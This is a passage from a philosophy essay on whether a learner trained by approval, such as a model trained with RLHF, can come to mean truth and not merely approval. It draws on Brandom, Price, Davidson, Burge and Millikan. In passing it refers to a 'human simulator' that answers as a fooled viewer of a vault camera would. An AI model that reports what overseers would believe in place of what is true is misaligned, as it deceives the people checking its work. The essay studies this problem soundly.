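The same test distinguishes "Whales are fish" from "Everyone approves of 'Whales are fish'". If whales have lungs and no fish does, then whales aren't fish, but everyone could still approve of the sentence. If a biologist in Oslo rejects the sentence, then not everyone approves of it, but whales could still be fish. The two claims also have different consequences. From the first, a listener may conclude that a whale in the bay has gills. From the second, she may conclude that nobody will contradict her if she calls it a fish. Brandom says that one claim entails another when everything incompatible with the second is also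 incompatible with the first. By that definition, universal approval of "Whales are fish" does not entail that whales are fish.

If a fishing village uses "fish" to mean any finned animal that lives in the sea, and nobody there expects a fish to have gills, the villagers make no mistake when they call a whale a fish. They are wrong only if calling it a fish also commits them to something false of the whale, such as its having gills. People decide together what calling an animal a fish implies, but their agreement doesn't make those implications true of a particular animal, so they can all be wrong.

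Brandom's test shows that a practice of accepting and rejecting claims can contain sentences whose content is independent of acceptance. It doesn't show that everyone who can use those sentences grasps the independence. A learner could pick up the right verdicts from approval alone if people judge enough complicated sentences. People will reject "If everyone approves of 'Whales are fish', then whales are fish", and a learner who copies them will reject it too. The human simulator from the vault example would deny that a diamond must be safe just because people believe it is, since people deny this too, but it would still answer as a fooled viewer would.

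### Speakers who let disagreements pass

Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, approached the truth norm by imagining people without it. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), he distinguished three norms that apply to assertions:

1. Sincerity: it is wrong to assert something you don't believe.
2. Justification: it is wrong to assert something for which you lack adequate grounds of your own.
3. Truth: if things are not as you say, your assertion is wrong, even if you believe it and have good grounds.

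The father in the whale example may satisfy the first two norms, since he believes that whales are fish and perhaps read it in a book he had good reason to trust. Only the third norm gives anyone a reason to fault him.

Price's imagined speakers, whom he calls Mo'ans, have the first two norms but not the third. They express opinions much as other people express preferences. If one says that whales are fish and another says they are not, each can check whether the other is sincere and has thought the matter through. If so, they have nothing more to discuss, and their disagreements, in Price's phrase, "slide past one another". Price thought the truth norm prevents this by making disagreement count as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, which gives both speakers a motive to offer reasons and look for more evidence. This is the friction of his title, and he thought it convenient because people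 generally benefit from arguing things out.

Price's main opponent was Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of the paper at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. They agreed about a good deal. Knowles (2026) notes that both thought it futile to reduce truth to justification or usefulness, but that they disagreed about whether truth is a norm. Rorty denied that it was a norm or a goal of inquiry.

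Rorty gave his reasons in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (1995). Someone who doubts that a belief is true can check it only by looking for reasons for and against it, so the distinction between truth and justification doesn't change what she does. Rorty did keep a cautionary use of "true". Saying that a belief is justified but perhaps not true warns that a better-informed audience, possibly a future one, might reject it. On this view, saying that everyone in the village could be wrong about whales means that somebody elsewhere or later might persuade them otherwise.

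Rorty is right about a person deciding what to believe now, but his argument is less convincing when two people disagree. When Adam said that Walt Disney was on television on Tuesday, he may have had a perfectly good reason, such as a friend's word. His mother could grant that and still tell him he was wrong. Rorty could answer that she was comparing his reasons with her own better ones. But then Adam has to care that her reasons are better. A Mo'an child would accept that his mother had excellent grounds for her opinion and still keep his own. Price's third norm adds the assumption that Adam and his mother can't both be right about the day.

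Yet Price's account is vulnerable to the approval-versus-truth objection. Each speaker has to apply the third norm by her own judgment, so in practice she disapproves of those who disagree with her. A group that only punished dissent would look much the same from outside, and it could end its disagreements by settling on "Whales are fish". To tell the two groups apart, an observer would have to watch what happens after somebody cuts a whale open. Speakers with a truth norm will say that they were wrong all along, whereas people who only want agreement might switch to the new opinion with no reason to call the old one a mistake.

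Some philosophers have tried to supply a standard that goes beyond present opinion. Charles Peirce, the nineteenth-century founder of pragmatism, linked truth to the opinion that inquiry would finally settle on. Price argued that this idea could not provide an effective truth norm. Atkin, in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction*, replies that it can if people treat it as a hope that guides inquiry. Two villagers who hope that enough investigation would bring them to agree have a reason to keep investigating and to distrust an agreement they reached by shouting.

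*Truth's dialectical role* (2024) questions whether approval is the right notion to build on. Price holds that speakers use "true" and "false" to express approval and disapproval of each other's assertions. The paper starts instead from Brandom's account of assertion and holds that speakers use these words to acknowledge, or refuse to acknowledge, the authority that someone claims by asserting something. When the sister tells the father "That's not true", she is then refusing to let him vouch for the claim in their conversation, whatever she feels about his having made it. On this account, Price's main argument fails against deflationism, the view that calling a sentence true does little more than repeat it.

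Nobody has observed a community of Mo'ans, and Price's claim that arguing does people good is a conjecture about human life. The thought experiment still shows what a learner would miss if she were told only whether her remarks were sincere and reasonable. She might learn to speak carefully without ever seeing why her father's "yes" could have been a mistake.

### Truth, or only treating claims as true

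Suppose the people of two islands share Price's three norms, keep score as Brandom describes and argue equally hard. Everyone on both islands agrees that the large animals offshore have gills. This is true on one island, but on the other the animals have lungs and nobody has ever looked inside one. Since the two practices are alike in every way, the practices can't explain why one people is right and the other wrong.

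Price would not be troubled by this. In the later *Global Expressivism and Alethic Pluralism*, he calls his view about truth itself "resolutely expressivist". He wants to explain what people do when they call things true, and he doesn't think there is a further property of truth to explain. Brandom's position is similar. When the sister marks the father's belief as a mistake, she is judging it by her own view of what is so, and she could be wrong. According to Brandom, all speakers share the distinction between what is so and what is merely taken to be so, but not a list of what belongs on each side.

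"The animals have gills" is true if the animals have gills, and a biologist who examines one can explain the rest. It would be unfair to ask a theory of social norms to explain much more than how people come to hold their claims to that standard and to regard their own agreement as open to correction. Brandom and Price both explain this, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks that a practice made of approvals could only produce a standard of approval.

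It is harder to explain why the islanders' sentence is about gills. If the rules for a word concerned only which sentences follow from which, a system of sentences could fit together without being connected to anything outside it. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, describes this as a challenge for every theory that explains meaning by norms of inference, because people also apply ordinary descriptive words to what they perceive without inferring anything. He takes his answer from Sellars, who had included responses to things in the pattern from the beginning, so that his trainers had to look at the cup as well as listen to the child.

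Brandom includes such responses too, as reliable habits of reacting differently to different things. He compares them to iron, which rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. Unlike iron's responses, people's are claims, which have consequences and are incompatible with some other claims. But a girl who reliably says "whale" when a whale surfaces also reliably says it when a certain pattern of light reaches her eyes and, in a well-run classroom, when her teacher is about to approve of the word. Under the norms, she may not treat "It's a whale" and "My teacher will approve" as the same claim, but the norms don't by themselves explain how her word came to be about the animal. Donald Davidson tried to explain this with two speakers and an object that both can see.

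### What a participant has to be able to do

Brandom gives the example of a parrot that squawks "red" in front of red things as reliably as a child does. The parrot still hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't treat "red" as excluding "green" or as implying "coloured". A participant in the practice must know at least some of what her words commit her to, and notice when two of her claims are incompatible.

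*Reasoning and Representing*, a lecture handout by Brandom (2025), includes both assertion and denial in a minimal model of the practice, where assertion expresses accepting and denial expresses rejecting. A learner who only has her own remarks accepted or rejected is not yet taking part in this practice. She must also accept and reject what others say, including what her teachers say.

The truth norm also requires the girl to understand that someone can accept a claim, have good grounds for it and still be wrong. She has to apply this to the people whose approval taught her the word and, in time, to herself. Suppose she tells her father that the whale has a hole for breathing, and he insists that it is a fish. If she gives in because he sounds cross, her reason for changing her mind has little to do with whales. But she might ask him how a fish could need such a hole, and then she is treating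 their disagreement as one that facts about the animal can help settle. She can do this even if she loses the argument or is mistaken about the hole.

None of the accounts expects a two-year-old to manage all this. For Sellars, adults call her noises words "only by courtesy and anticipation" until she understands how they function, and Williams's masters treat a novice's remark as a judgement before she can defend it. This courtesy helps the hopeful side of the reply by explaining how a child can say something false before she has any idea of truth. But if a word's standard of correctness comes from how adults treat it, the child's use of the word gives no evidence about what guides her. A child who had learned only to say what pleased adults would sound the same for a while, and they would treat her words the same way.

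## 1982 to 2020: Davidson's argument from two speakers and a shared object

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how a child's word "table" comes to be about the table, rather than the light reaching her eyes or the smile her teacher is about to give. He answered that this requires a second creature who responds to both the table and the child. He called this triangulation.

Davidson introduced the idea in the last paragraph of "Rational Animals" (1982) and, as Steven Michael James points out, never wrote an article about it alone. Readers have to piece the argument together from that essay, "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), "The Second Person" (1992) and "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), all of which appear in his *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He set it out more continuously in "Externalisms", the opening paper of a 1996 conference on his work.

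The name comes from surveying. Someone bolted to the ground can tell in which direction a tree lies but often not how far away it is. If a second person takes a bearing from another spot and the two compare their results, the lines cross at the tree. In 1982 Davidson offered this only as an analogy, in the absence of a proof. With the later essays, it becomes an argument:

1. What a basic word such as "table" means depends partly on what typically causes people to say it.
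2. Every use of the word has many causes, from the table to the light, the eye and the nerves.
3. Nothing about one creature's responses, taken alone, picks out one of these causes.
4. When two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, they pick out the cause they share.
5. Each comes to expect the thing when the other responds. This expectation sometimes fails, which leaves room for error.
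6. A creature that means or thinks anything must grasp that it could be in error.
7. It can grasp this only by communicating with another creature.

Davidson concluded that language and thought are impossible without at least two creatures and a world they share. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" he added that knowledge of one's own mind, knowledge of other minds and knowledge of the world each require the other two.

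Step 6 is easy to doubt, because a toddler may expect juice in her cup without any idea of what an expectation is. The course handout *24.500 Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) calls it defensible that nobody can have the concept of a belief without the concept of objective truth, but says that a further argument is needed to show that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. Davidson's reason for the step was that a creature with no idea of being wrong may sort things very well without judging them. The step is more plausible for words than for all thought, because a speaker who had no idea that "That's a table" could be false would hardly be claiming that anything was a table.

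### A child, a teacher and a table

In "The Second Person", as *24.500 Topics in Philosophy of Mind* quotes it, Davidson finds three patterns in the lesson. The child responds to tables in similar ways, the teacher finds tables similar, and the teacher finds the child's responses to them similar. The teacher can therefore trace the child's response and his own to a common cause. That cause is the table, because the two don't share retinal images or brain activity. Davidson thought that without the teacher, nothing would make the child's word a response to something across the room rather than to something on her skin.

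This deals with how far away the cause is. But in "The Emergence of Thought" Davidson described the cause as doubly indeterminate, because it is also unclear which part or aspect of it matters. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls these two difficulties the distance problem and the aspect problem. When the child and the teacher look at a table, they are both looking at something brown, something flat and a piece of furniture. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, takes Davidson to rely here on comparing cases. If the child also says "table" in front of a white table but not in front of a brown door, the colour can't be what prompts her.

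Now suppose the teacher has thrown a cloth over a packing crate. The child sees a flat top with a cloth hanging from it and says "table". The teacher, who knows what is underneath, says "no". Until now he could expect a table whenever she said the word, and this time his expectation fails. This doesn't yet show that she has made a mistake, though an onlooker might say so. So far the two creatures only have different habits, and neither habit is wrong just because it differs from the other.

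Adding more people wouldn't help. In *Externalisms*, Davidson observes that all the sunflowers in a field turn to the sun together, yet none of them follows a rule. He also denies that correction is enough. If a teacher punishes the child whenever she says something different from him, fear of punishment can teach her only that other people dislike what she did. This counts against Skinner's account. It also supports part of the approval-versus-truth objection, since a learner who got only approval and disapproval would have no reason to distinguish a mistake from an unpopular remark.

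Kripke had described a child who says "table" when, and only when, adults see a table, so the adults credit her with mastering the word. Davidson thought this described a habit that matched the adults' habit, which the child might have had even without training. To master the word, she must also understand that "That's a table" can be false even though somebody has said it. He thought a child who understands this shows it by sometimes changing her mind because a new observation fits better, and not because other people disagree with her. The child in the lesson might lift the cloth, see the slats of the crate and take back what she said.

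The difference between a child's responses and her teacher's leaves room for the idea of error, but Davidson doubted that anyone could ever explain how she acquires that idea and so gets from the first condition to the second. He also denied that thought or error can be defined in terms that don't already assume them, so he offered triangulation as something thought requires, not as a way to produce it.

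### Triangulation without language

Animals can do part of this. Davidson imagines two lionesses working together to corner a gazelle. Each watches the gazelle and how the other lioness reacts when the gazelle changes direction. Their lines of sight meet at the gazelle, which gives an observer a reason to call it the object of their responses. That reason doesn't depend only on what the observer happens to notice. Verheggen calls this primitive triangulation because neither animal needs a language or any idea of what a gazelle is.

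Each animal must connect the other's responses with things in the world that it also responds to itself. Responding to each other, as fish do when they swim in formation, isn't enough. Some primates make one sound for eagles, another for snakes and a third for lions. A member of the group that hears the eagle sound can hide without having seen the bird. Davidson calls this a double take on the world, because the animal can learn about a danger from its own senses or from another animal's response.

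Davidson's most elaborate example is an African bird that likes honey but can't open a hive. It flies above human honey-hunters to show them the way, corrects their course when they stray, and gets a share of the honey afterwards. The example includes a shared object, correction and reward, but Davidson saw no reason to think that the bird has any idea of a mistake, because it follows a set pattern. Even if he was wrong about the bird, he was asking for more than a partner who corrects and a learner who gets a reward.

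In linguistic triangulation, the two parties talk about the shared object. If the child says "It's a table" and the teacher says "It's a crate", both can look underneath, and both can understand the result as showing that one of them was wrong. They needn't use the same words, as long as each can interpret the other. In Davidson's example, one creature says "Cow" and the other connects cows with its own word, "Vache". This is why he thought that a language needs at least two speakers but doesn't need a community that speaks alike.

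### What this does for the reply from childhood

If Davidson is right, the fact that a child learned "table" through her teacher's responses doesn't show that the word is about those responses, because they are part of what connects her word with the table. Similarly, a surveyor who needs a colleague's bearing to locate a tree is still measuring the tree's position. The tu quoque reply would then be more than a complaint about double standards, since depending on other people would be a normal condition of talking about anything.

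But the responses that help fix what the child's word means are responses to the object, and they needn't be approving. The teacher could also help by putting a cup on the table, or by saying "table" before the child has said anything. Praising her clear voice would not help, because he would not be responding to the table. Nor would it help if he responded to the table but she said "table" whenever his face brightened, because she would be responding only to him. The reply therefore has to show that the approver and the learner both respond to the same object. In RLHF, someone responds to the model's words, but it is less clear that there is an object to which both respond.

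This demand applies only to basic words. Verheggen explains that, on Davidson's view, people can learn many words through other words and can talk about things they have never encountered. But their history with language must lead back, directly or indirectly, to situations in which they responded to things with somebody else.

Davidson's account also complicates the whale example. Davidson says that when a child is first learning a word, it must, for her, apply to the first things people show her. She can't yet doubt whether it fits them, because for her the lesson gives the sound its meaning. This holds even if the teacher has mistaken fake cows for real ones. If the father taught his daughter "fish" with pictures of trout and whales, her first "fish" covers both, and she has made no mistake about the whale. She can be wrong about it only later, once she has connected the word with something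 like gills or has learned it from trout alone.

So someone who approves a child's early uses of a word has a good deal of power over what it covers, but that doesn't mean the word is grounded in approval. The father's examples of "fish" pick out some animals that swim, so his daughter's word may still apply to a trout even if he later denies that a trout is a fish.

### Whether a second creature helps

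*24.500 Topics in Philosophy of Mind* objects that Davidson's argument in "The Second Person" confuses how people find out what a child is talking about with what makes it true that she is talking about it. The teacher may need to compare the child's responses with his own before he can tell that she means the table, but she might mean it whether or not anyone can tell. Davidson anticipated this objection. In a passage that Verheggen quotes, he says that the problem is not one of verifying what a creature responds to, because without a second creature "there can be no answer to the question". His claim still depends on step 3, that a lone creature's responses leave the cause open, and on the assumption that a second creature's responses would settle it.

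Ludwig attacks that assumption with the example of two people on a couch watching television. They respond to each other and to the same thing, but it is unclear which thing, because events in the Middle East, the television station, the cable box, the screen and the light just in front of it have all caused both their responses. Davidson had suggested elsewhere that people are responding to the nearest cause they share. On that rule, the two viewers would be talking about light. The judges in the vault example are in the same position, since the nearest cause they share is the camera's picture.

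The viewers can reduce the ambiguity by comparing occasions. If one of them travels to the place in the news and sees it, the place will cause responses in her that no screen helped to cause. But a creature can also compare occasions alone. It can look at a table, turn away and look again, walk round the table, and touch what it has just seen. Ludwig notes that Verheggen defends Davidson's conclusion but doesn't think that company helps animals without language here. She thinks that people may describe even a solitary creature as responding to things at a distance, and that the hard problem is which aspect of those things it responds to.

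Ludwig takes this further by imagining two castaways. By a freak accident, sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island combine into an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy, Robin, seems to build a shelter and pick blackberries. When she goes back to a bush and finds no berries, she makes sounds like an English sentence saying that it is the same bush because it stands by the rock that looks like a duck's head. A second island has another Robin and also Friday, a copy of the original person's best friend. They meet and become inseparable. One day, when Robin says the same thing about an empty bush, Friday seems to answer that their bush was next to a rock that looked like a rabbit.

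Ludwig asks what the second island has that the first lacks. Suppose somebody could interpret the solitary Robin's sounds in two very different ways, one ordinary and one odd, and nothing she does settles which is right. The same goes for Friday before he meets her. Once they start to talk, the odd interpretations of the two should fit together just as the ordinary ones do, so their conversation would be as ambiguous as her monologue. But if Robin's behaviour when she is alone does settle what she means, she didn't need Friday for her sounds to have a meaning.

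Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a log in a swamp and produces an exact copy of himself. He denied that the copy would have thoughts, because thoughts about things require a history of dealings with things of that kind. By the same reasoning, Robin would have no thoughts about blackberries on her first morning. But after several weeks of picking them she has that history, and on the first island she has acquired it alone, so the requirement doesn't show that a second speaker is needed.

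### Verheggen's defence

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, answers that Ludwig is wrong to watch the castaways from outside and ask which interpretation fits their behaviour. She thinks behaviour seen this way will always leave the aspect problem unsolved, because any set of causes has endless features in common. Only the speaker can settle which causes count as the same for her word, and an observer has to talk with her to find out.

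Verheggen builds the rest of her argument on this. Suppose Robin has to settle which plants count as the same as the first one she called a blackberry bush. If whatever seems the same to her is the same, she can't apply her word wrongly, and it has no standard of correct use. So she must be able to distinguish what seems the same from what is the same, and that distinction is the concept of objectivity. Verheggen concludes that nobody can fix what a word means without this concept. Many readers had found two separate arguments in Davidson, one on what words are about and another on how people get the idea of truth. Verheggen thinks triangulation accounts for both together or for neither.

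On her view, speakers can have the concept because they can disagree about something in front of them and settle the matter in a way that isn't up to either of them. In Verheggen's example, which Ludwig quotes from an earlier book, a solitary creature comes to a bush where she expects blackberries and finds none. She may decide that it is the same bush, now empty, or that she has taken a wrong turn, and whichever she decides will be right as far as she is concerned. Two people who disagree about the bush have to work it out between them.

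Ludwig objects that this story already assumes the ability it is supposed to explain. Two people can disagree about a bush only if they have thoughts about it and some idea that one of them must be wrong. A solitary creature with the same abilities could also find that new evidence contradicts what she believed. Verheggen replies that she grants thoughts to both the pair and the solitary creature at the start, to see which could also have the concept of objectivity. She concludes that only the pair could, and that since thoughts require this concept, the solitary creature did not have thoughts after all.

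This is a fair way to argue, and it deals with the charge that Verheggen has simply assumed thoughts without accounting for them. She admits that her account is circular, since it explains meaning by describing people who already mean things, but denies that the circle is vicious, because we still learn from it something that meaning requires. Her argument then depends heavily on the claim that a solitary creature is the only judge of what is correct, and Ludwig asks in passing whether the creature's wrong decisions won't have consequences. If Robin decides that this is the bush by the stream and sets off for water, she may walk all afternoon and stay thirsty. She can explain this by deciding that the stream has dried up, but two people could also agree that it had dried up when it hadn't.

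Verheggen herself says that speakers together settle the conditions under which a word is correct, but don't decide when those conditions are met. It is hard to see why the second point couldn't also be true of Robin. But she has no one to object when she changes the conditions to suit herself. That is a real disadvantage, and another person would be extremely useful to her, but it doesn't show that she could never notice a mistake.

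Ludwig also questions Davidson's assumption that something independently specifiable determines what a thought is about. One could deny this and treat being about something as a basic feature of minds, which nothing else explains. According to Ludwig, Davidson supports the assumption by saying that meaning is public and that thought requires language, but then uses it to argue that thought requires language. Verheggen answers that philosophers who want to know what meaning is shouldn't give up on an explanation so early. This is a good reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't show that one exists.

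If nobody has thoughts without the concept of objectivity, and nobody has that concept without language, it is also unclear what a one-year-old has while she is learning her first words. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, argues that Davidson's notion of thought suits questions about knowledge but can't explain how thought emerges, and looks for continuities instead. But Davidson wrote in 1990 that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it surely is in a developing child. This makes steps 6 and 7 sound less absolute, and it fits the slow apprenticeship that Sellars and Williams described.

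If Ludwig is right, Davidson has to give up only the claim that a thinker must actually have communicated with somebody. Ludwig allows that she may still have to be capable of it. The reply from childhood can still stand, because it needs only the weaker claim that learning from other people's responses is one way to get words about objects. But the careful objector also gains something, because if Robin could learn about her bush by looking, touching and going hungry, then those may also be what connect a child's words to things, with her teacher only helping. Tyler Burge's view that the normal cause of a perceptual belief determines what it is about doesn't require a second creature either.

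### Why a typed conversation is not enough

Davidson applied the argument to machines in "Turing's Test" (1990). In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from the typed answers which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. Davidson thought this prediction was probably right, but he doubted that the game could show whether the computer was thinking.

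Davidson first simplified Turing's test by removing the woman, since tricks and cleverness affect how well people tell two players apart. The interrogator now questions one hidden object and decides whether it thinks. Davidson accepted that if its answers were in good English, fit the questions and seemed to show knowledge of the world, this couldn't be an accident, and knowledge of English and of the world must lie behind them. But that knowledge might belong to a programmer who understood the words, connected them with things, and gave the machine only rules that connect words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in "Dogs bark", even though the machine meant nothing by it.

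Some critics had complained that Turing considered only outward behaviour. Davidson accepted that restriction but thought the interrogator sees too little of what is outwardly observable. She has the machine's words but can't observe how they depend on events and objects that she and the machine could both respond to. He proposed letting her see the machine and watch it interact with the world, so that the two would have objects in common, as the teacher and child have the table. The machine would need a body with some way of perceiving things, though not necessarily human senses, since blind people perceive many of the same things that sighted people do.

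Even then she might have to watch for a long time. Davidson borrowed an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a man who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", animals that looked exactly like dogs but weren't. When the man meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he sounds right but is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. A computer with a camera and a suitable program could also say "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range. Davidson held that it can't mean dog by the word if it has never had anything to do with dogs. With people, an interrogator can usually take the history for granted, because having a human body is good evidence of having learned words in the usual way.

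Passing Turing's test doesn't settle whether a machine means anything, because an interrogator can't tell from typed answers alone whether the machine or its programmer connected the words with things. But a machine that passes may still mean a great deal. The stronger claim, that a machine without the right history means nothing, is harder to defend. It requires an account of which histories are the right ones, and Davidson admitted that this was unclear. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, whatever its material, provided that it could learn, and had learned, from causal interaction with the world.

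Davidson required only that a thought about squid somehow lead back to squid. A woman who knows them from a book meets this condition, because somebody who wrote about squid, or taught the writer, had seen one. Davidson granted that knowledge of dogs had probably also played some part in the history of a computer that says "That's a dog", but he didn't think this necessarily gave the computer any knowledge of dogs. The woman has at least looked at other animals with other people, and learned some of her words that way. The words of a machine that had learned only from text would lead back to dogs that other people had seen, but not to anything the machine had responded to together with someone else.

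## 1984 to 2010: perception and practical success as ties to the world

Even without a companion, Ludwig's castaway Robin can see her blackberry bush and will go hungry when it is bare. Several philosophers have tried to use abilities like hers to explain what thoughts and signs are about. Tyler Burge starts from perception, Ruth Millikan from the past usefulness of signs, and defenders of success semantics from what makes an action succeed. If any of them is right, a child's words could be about animals because of what people see and do, and her father's approval would only help her learn them.

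### One size at many distances

When a dog runs away from a girl, its image on her retina shrinks, but the dog doesn't seem to her to shrink. Psychologists call this size constancy. Similar constancies hold for shape, as when she sees a plate from an angle, and for colour, as when a cloud dims the light. Burge, an American philosopher, made these constancies the centre of his theory of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010).

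The same pattern of light reaching an eye could have come from different things. A half-metre-tall dog five metres away takes up about the same angle as a one-metre-tall statue of a dog ten metres away. The girl's visual system arrives at one interpretation through automatic processes. Burge thinks these processes follow law-like principles, but the girl doesn't apply the principles or know them. Her visual system doesn't represent them either, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.

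Perception can be wrong. In an Ames room, which looks rectangular through a peephole but has a slanting back wall, one of two equally tall people looks like a giant. Burge uses the possibility of such errors to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity, such as an amoeba's response to light. Biologists can explain the amoeba's movements without saying that it got the light right or wrong, but psychologists can't explain the Ames room illusion without saying that the viewer sees one person as bigger than he is. Burge holds that perceptual constancies are enough for perception, and he conjectures that they are also necessary.

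This suggests an answer to the distance problem, which Davidson thought a lone creature could not solve. As the dog runs, the light reaching the girl's eye keeps changing, but she sees the dog as the same size, so her response follows the dog and not the light. She doesn't need anyone to watch the dog with her, or the idea that she might be mistaken. Burge complains that Davidson demanded a concept of objectivity, and even beliefs about beliefs, from anyone who represents the physical world. The *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that Burge finds perception in infants and many animals because it doesn't require them to represent the conditions that make it possible.

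A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepts this criticism but finds Burge unfair to Davidson on one point. Burge takes him to hold that a person must actually have been interpreted by someone else before she can represent her surroundings. But Davidson also described triangulation as coming before language and thought and making both possible. Burge and Davidson still disagree about an infant who has never shared her reactions with anyone. Burge holds that she can see a dog, while Davidson holds that her responses have no particular content.

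But vision alone doesn't give her the category of dogs. Burge's list of what vision represents includes shape, colour, motion, texture and spatial relations, and perhaps danger, food and members of one's own species. Recognising something as a piano or a teacup takes further abilities. So the sight of a whale would make a girl doubt a father who called it a teapot, but it would give her little reason to doubt one who called it a fish.

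The reviewer thinks this list is too short, and that people can learn to perceive many more kinds of thing. That seems right for adults, who don't appear to work out from colours and edges that they are looking at a baseball bat. But if experience extends what a child can see, the people who teach her may influence what she sees, which would make her sight a less independent check on what they tell her.

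### Signs that have served their users

Seeing an animal doesn't explain how a sound comes to mean that animal. Millikan's explanation, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), begins with what things are for. A thing's proper function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. Since a function depends on this history, a thing can have a function it can't perform, as Millikan emphasised in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). For example, pumping blood is still the function of a heart too malformed to do it.

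A sign has a producer and a consumer, who uses it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the two as having evolved together, so that each can normally do its job only if the other does. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau applies this to alarm calls like those Davidson described. Vervet monkeys in Kenya look up when they hear one of their calls. That call means that there is an eagle, because looking up helps a monkey survive when there is one.

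On Millikan's account, a monkey's call can be false even if monkeys have no concept of a mistake. If a monkey gives the eagle call when there is no eagle, the call is false even if the whole troop looks up and no monkey ever finds out. The troop's agreement doesn't make the call true, because looking up together saved their ancestors only when there was an eagle.

Most calls could even be false. Suppose that failing to call when there is an eagle harms the troop a thousand times as much as a needless look at the sky. The troop is then better off if monkeys call whenever the chance of an eagle is above about one in a thousand. Monkeys that did so would usually be wrong, but the call would still mean an eagle, because the rare true calls explain why monkeys keep making and responding to it.

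Replying to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Millikan says that she fixes a sign's content only by the historically normal conditions for its consumers to use it successfully, without relying on what causes the producer to make it. Shea wanted to add that the sign must carry information about the condition by correlating with it. Withrington has since proposed that whatever a signal represents must also be among the causes that prompt the sender. Under a requirement of this kind, a girl who said "fish" only when her father's face brightened would not be signalling fish, however useful her remark was to somebody else in the room.

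Human sentences also have functions, on this view. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan holds that indicative sentences have roughly the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and that a process much like natural selection keeps such forms in use. Some sentences also direct the hearer. In an example from *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), a parent says "we don't eat peas with our fingers", which both describes what people do and directs the child to do it. A father's "yes, a fish" may likewise describe the whale and encourage his daughter to keep using the word, but the description is false even if the encouragement works.

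The approval-versus-truth objection returns if we consider only how the word has helped the girl. If saying "fish" has brought her nothing except smiles, its success has depended on somebody being ready to smile. Millikan can answer that the girl copied the word from people whose hearers had caught, cooked and avoided fish with its help, so her "fish" has the same function as theirs, even when she misuses it.

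This answer applies to more than children. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses Millikan's theory to argue that what language models write can be meaningful even if they have no mental states that are about anything. An inherited function is a good reason to say that the sentence is about fish. But that function is the same whether a speaker pays attention to fish or only to smiles, since both speakers have copied the same word.

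Burge objected instead that Millikan and Fred Dretske, who also explained error by biological function, belonged to a long tradition of confusing accuracy with practical success. He imagined an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. If the false alarms also make the animal stronger and more agile, they help it survive, yet the animal is still wrong each time that a predator is there. Burge concluded that there is a "root mismatch" between failing to represent something correctly and failing to perform a biological function.

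False alarms that do little damage are no problem for Millikan, because she doesn't say that every false alarm is harmful. She could also say that exercise explains why the animal runs at all, but only predators explain why it runs from things shaped like predators. This reply is less convincing if exercise helped the animal's ancestors as much as escaping did. The detector would then have two historical explanations, and someone who insists that it represents predators would need a reason other than usefulness.

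### Beliefs that make actions succeed

Success semantics explains what a belief is about by what the believer could achieve by acting on it. The idea comes from *Facts and Propositions* (1927), the British philosopher Frank Ramsey's contribution to a symposium with G. E. Moore. Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Saying that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous could mean that its actions are useful "if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous", and the belief is true if they are poisonous.

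Ramsey then turned from this kind of belief to beliefs that people express in words. He explained these differently, beginning with names that mean objects. He still gave usefulness a role, asking why anyone should want to believe what is so, if not because the effects are more often satisfactory. That is a reason for wanting true beliefs, but it doesn't explain what makes a child's word "caterpillar" mean caterpillars.

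J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. As Nanay (2012) reports in *Success semantics*, Whyte held that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it would cause in combination with any desire will fulfil that desire. Suppose a girl believes that a dog is behind the garden door. If she wants to stroke it, she opens the door, and if she is afraid of it, she goes round by the street. Either way, she gets what she wants if the dog is there.

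Whyte's phrase "any desire" matters because a learner who only ever wanted approval would succeed with the word "fish" whenever people approved of it, and her belief would then seem to be about their approval. Once she also wants to stroke some animals and avoid others, acting on the same belief has to satisfy those desires too, and approval can't make a missing dog appear. On this theory, her belief can be about something other than approval because she wants a variety of things.

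#### When false beliefs pay

People sometimes succeed because they are wrong. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, mentions someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte, and later Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, replied to such cases by arguing that one lucky action doesn't matter, because all the actions that might follow from a belief will succeed only if the belief is true. If the traveller tells a friend with an accurate watch to come at five, the friend will miss the train.

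The reply works less well for beliefs held without certainty. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes a bet that pays $500 if a given belief is false and costs nothing otherwise. Someone who only partly holds the belief should accept the bet, and she wins if the belief is false. Defenders of the theory answer that one should look at what she would do if she were certain, but the paper argues that this answer is unsatisfactory. A child learning a word is seldom certain, so this exception is significant.

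#### When other things go wrong

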